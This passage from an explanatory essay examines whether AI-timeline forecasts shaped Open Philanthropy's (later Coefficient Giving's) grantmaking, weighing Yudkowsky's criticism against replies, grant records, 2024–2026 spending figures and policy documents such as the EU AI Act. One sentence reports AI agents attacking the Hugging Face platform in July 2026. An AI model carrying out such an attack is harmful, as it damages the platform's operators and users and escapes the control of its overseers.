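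Another detailed reply came from a researcher who had worked at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher accepted that the organisation's overall view in about 2020 was a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but said those numbers had made little difference to technical grants because nearly everyone preferred to prepare for an early arrival. On this account, Yudkowsky could be wrong about what staff funded even if he was right about what they believed.

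Both people had a connection to the funder's money, but nothing in their replies shows that either made grants there. Yudkowsky's institute had also received a grant. Because both had some stake in the answer, documents from the time are more useful than their recollections.

Karnofsky's 2016 post is the strongest documentary evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. In it, he gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as a reason for making AI a high priority. Open Philanthropy's leader was therefore acting on the possibility that it would arrive well within Yudkowsky's 30 years, long before ChatGPT. A median date alone can't describe such a policy, because a funder with a median of 2050 can still make most of its grants to prepare for the chance that AGI arrives by 2036.

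The list of grants only partly supports the claim that most of the money was aimed at early arrival. A 2017 grant to OpenAI makes more sense if today's leading companies may build transformative AI than if unknown companies will do so in 2060. Scholarships and career advice make sense in either case. The list can't confirm the claim because it doesn't record which arrival dates each grant was meant for.

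The small grant to MIRI doesn't establish whether long timelines controlled funding either. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. Another had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the funder feared for its own credibility. If these second-hand accounts are right, MIRI received less money because of concerns about reputation, and the size of its grant is weak evidence about the effect of timelines.

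Several replies concerned beliefs at Oxford, which Yudkowsky had also criticised. The philosopher Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute drew their own forecasts for AGI. Their individual median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034, 17 years away. MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time. These accounts are good evidence that not everyone in these circles expected a long wait, but they don't show who received money.

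Yudkowsky has a better case on publicity. Before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast had a median of about 2050, and Davidson's put the chance of AGI by 2100 at only 20%. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the funder. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared that discussing near dates publicly would attract people to AI without convincing them it was dangerous. If that memory is accurate, some of the shortest forecasts were influencing private discussions.

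Davidson's compute-centric model, with its shorter timelines, came out two months after ChatGPT. The timing is more likely to reflect slow review than a decision by the funder to hold the report back until such views became respectable. A working version of the model existed by December 2021, and the former CHAI researcher said that these reports usually took more than a year, including a long round of expert review. The researcher also argued that a large organisation could hardly have changed its mind, revised the report and published it in two months.

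Yudkowsky was not satisfied by evidence that Open Philanthropy had prepared for AI to arrive early. He argued that researchers adjust their work to what a funder seems to believe, so grants offered "just in case" tend to produce harmful papers. The researcher from CHAI recalled that Open Philanthropy had tried to prevent such conformity. One of its staff had refused to share an opinion with grantees so that they wouldn't adopt it, which the researcher had found frustrating. That example doesn't show that the effort worked, and the researcher acknowledged that some grantees may have conformed anyway.

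### Did spending rise as the forecasts shortened?

Spending on at least one category of AI grants fell after 2022, the year Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, so shorter timelines did not lead to more funding in every category. 22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, searched the funder's public database in October 2024 and found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year. About 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Other technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from about $45 million to $9 million.

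The count took a few hours and covered only part of 2024, so the true fall may have been smaller. Still, a shorter forecast by one of the funder's main researchers didn't automatically bring more money to every kind of safety work. The shift towards evaluations could be a response to shorter timelines, since evaluations test existing systems, but the database doesn't record the reason.

Open Philanthropy announced that it aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. The forum commenter Cirstea called this potentially "wildly conservative" because many well-informed people now expected AGI within ten years. Cirstea guessed that the funder had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the previous year, so doubling would bring the total to at most $300 million.

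The actual increase was faster. The table shows the figures from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its AI total is so much larger than 22tom's partly because it includes security and field-building.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for more than $1 billion |
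| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also reported making decisions faster, and attributed both the increased funding and the faster pace to the need to act "at the speed the situation demands".

Some of the growth in AI funding has other explanations. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. AI funding grew by 109%, so AI's share of the total rose, but part of the increase would have happened even if AI had only kept pace with the other causes. Coefficient Giving had also begun to advise more donors. Biosecurity grants have grown about fivefold since 2024, nearly as fast as AI grants. Advanced AI may be part of the reason,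 since it could help people make biological weapons, but this is a different argument from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

AI spending was already doubling in 2025, while the funder's research teams were closing. The larger rise in 2026 came after they had closed, so a new report in the style of Davidson's is unlikely to have caused it. Grantmakers could see for themselves that AI systems were improving. Rosenfeld (2026), the funder's deputy director for catastrophic risks, wrote *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* for family and friends in April. In it, he explained why he thought AI could transform the world "in the coming years". Coefficient Giving published the letter as a statement of his personal views.

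The projects Coefficient Giving supports don't suggest that it firmly believes AGI will arrive by 2027. Alongside the spending figures, it launched Project Tailwind, which looks for founders to build new institutions around unsolved AI safety problems that nobody currently takes responsibility for. New institutions usually need time to hire people and gain experience, so the project makes more sense if AGI is at least several years away. At around the same time, the funder announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so greater urgency about AI had not displaced its other work.

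An older investment in Redwood Research had recently proved useful. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Redwood was one of the two main outside organisations that OpenAI called on when AI agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Having an experienced group available was valuable whether or not its funder had predicted the year of such an attack. Berger had been somewhat sceptical of the focus on AI when he joined more than a decade earlier.

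### Official reports and laws

Open Philanthropy opened its 2020 account of AI governance with the example of a report that led to a law. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded research on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Ash Carter, one of the researchers, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed behind with the senators' staff to draft legislation that funded dismantling the weapons. Nunn later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three to four weeks.

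A legislator credited the report and the report's author helped write the bill, which is unusually strong evidence of influence. In the cases below, officials used or avoided forecasts about advanced AI, but none of these cases has a similar link to Cotra's or Davidson's work.

In its 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI*, a committee of the British House of Lords judged existential risks from AI almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to do so within ten. It therefore wanted the government to monitor these risks without being distracted from more immediate harms and the technology's benefits. This is a documented case of a timeline affecting official advice, and it favoured waiting. The forecast was about catastrophe, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast of AGI. Someone could expect AGI within ten years and still accept the committee's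 estimates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow down, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The report leaves the choice of policies to governments. Officials can use it to check whether a plan would work on all three paths, but it doesn't give them a probability to use in a break-even calculation.

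The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 30 times the computation used for GPT-3 and about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply once a model's training crosses the threshold, so legislators didn't have to agree on when AGI would arrive.

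EU legislators had to assume that training computation is a reasonable guide to danger. Cotra's anchors and one version of Davidson's method rest on a similar assumption, that it is a guide to ability, but this resemblance doesn't show that either report influenced the law. The assumption can fail, since better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation. The European Commission can change the threshold for that reason, and will need evidence about what current models can do to decide when to change it.
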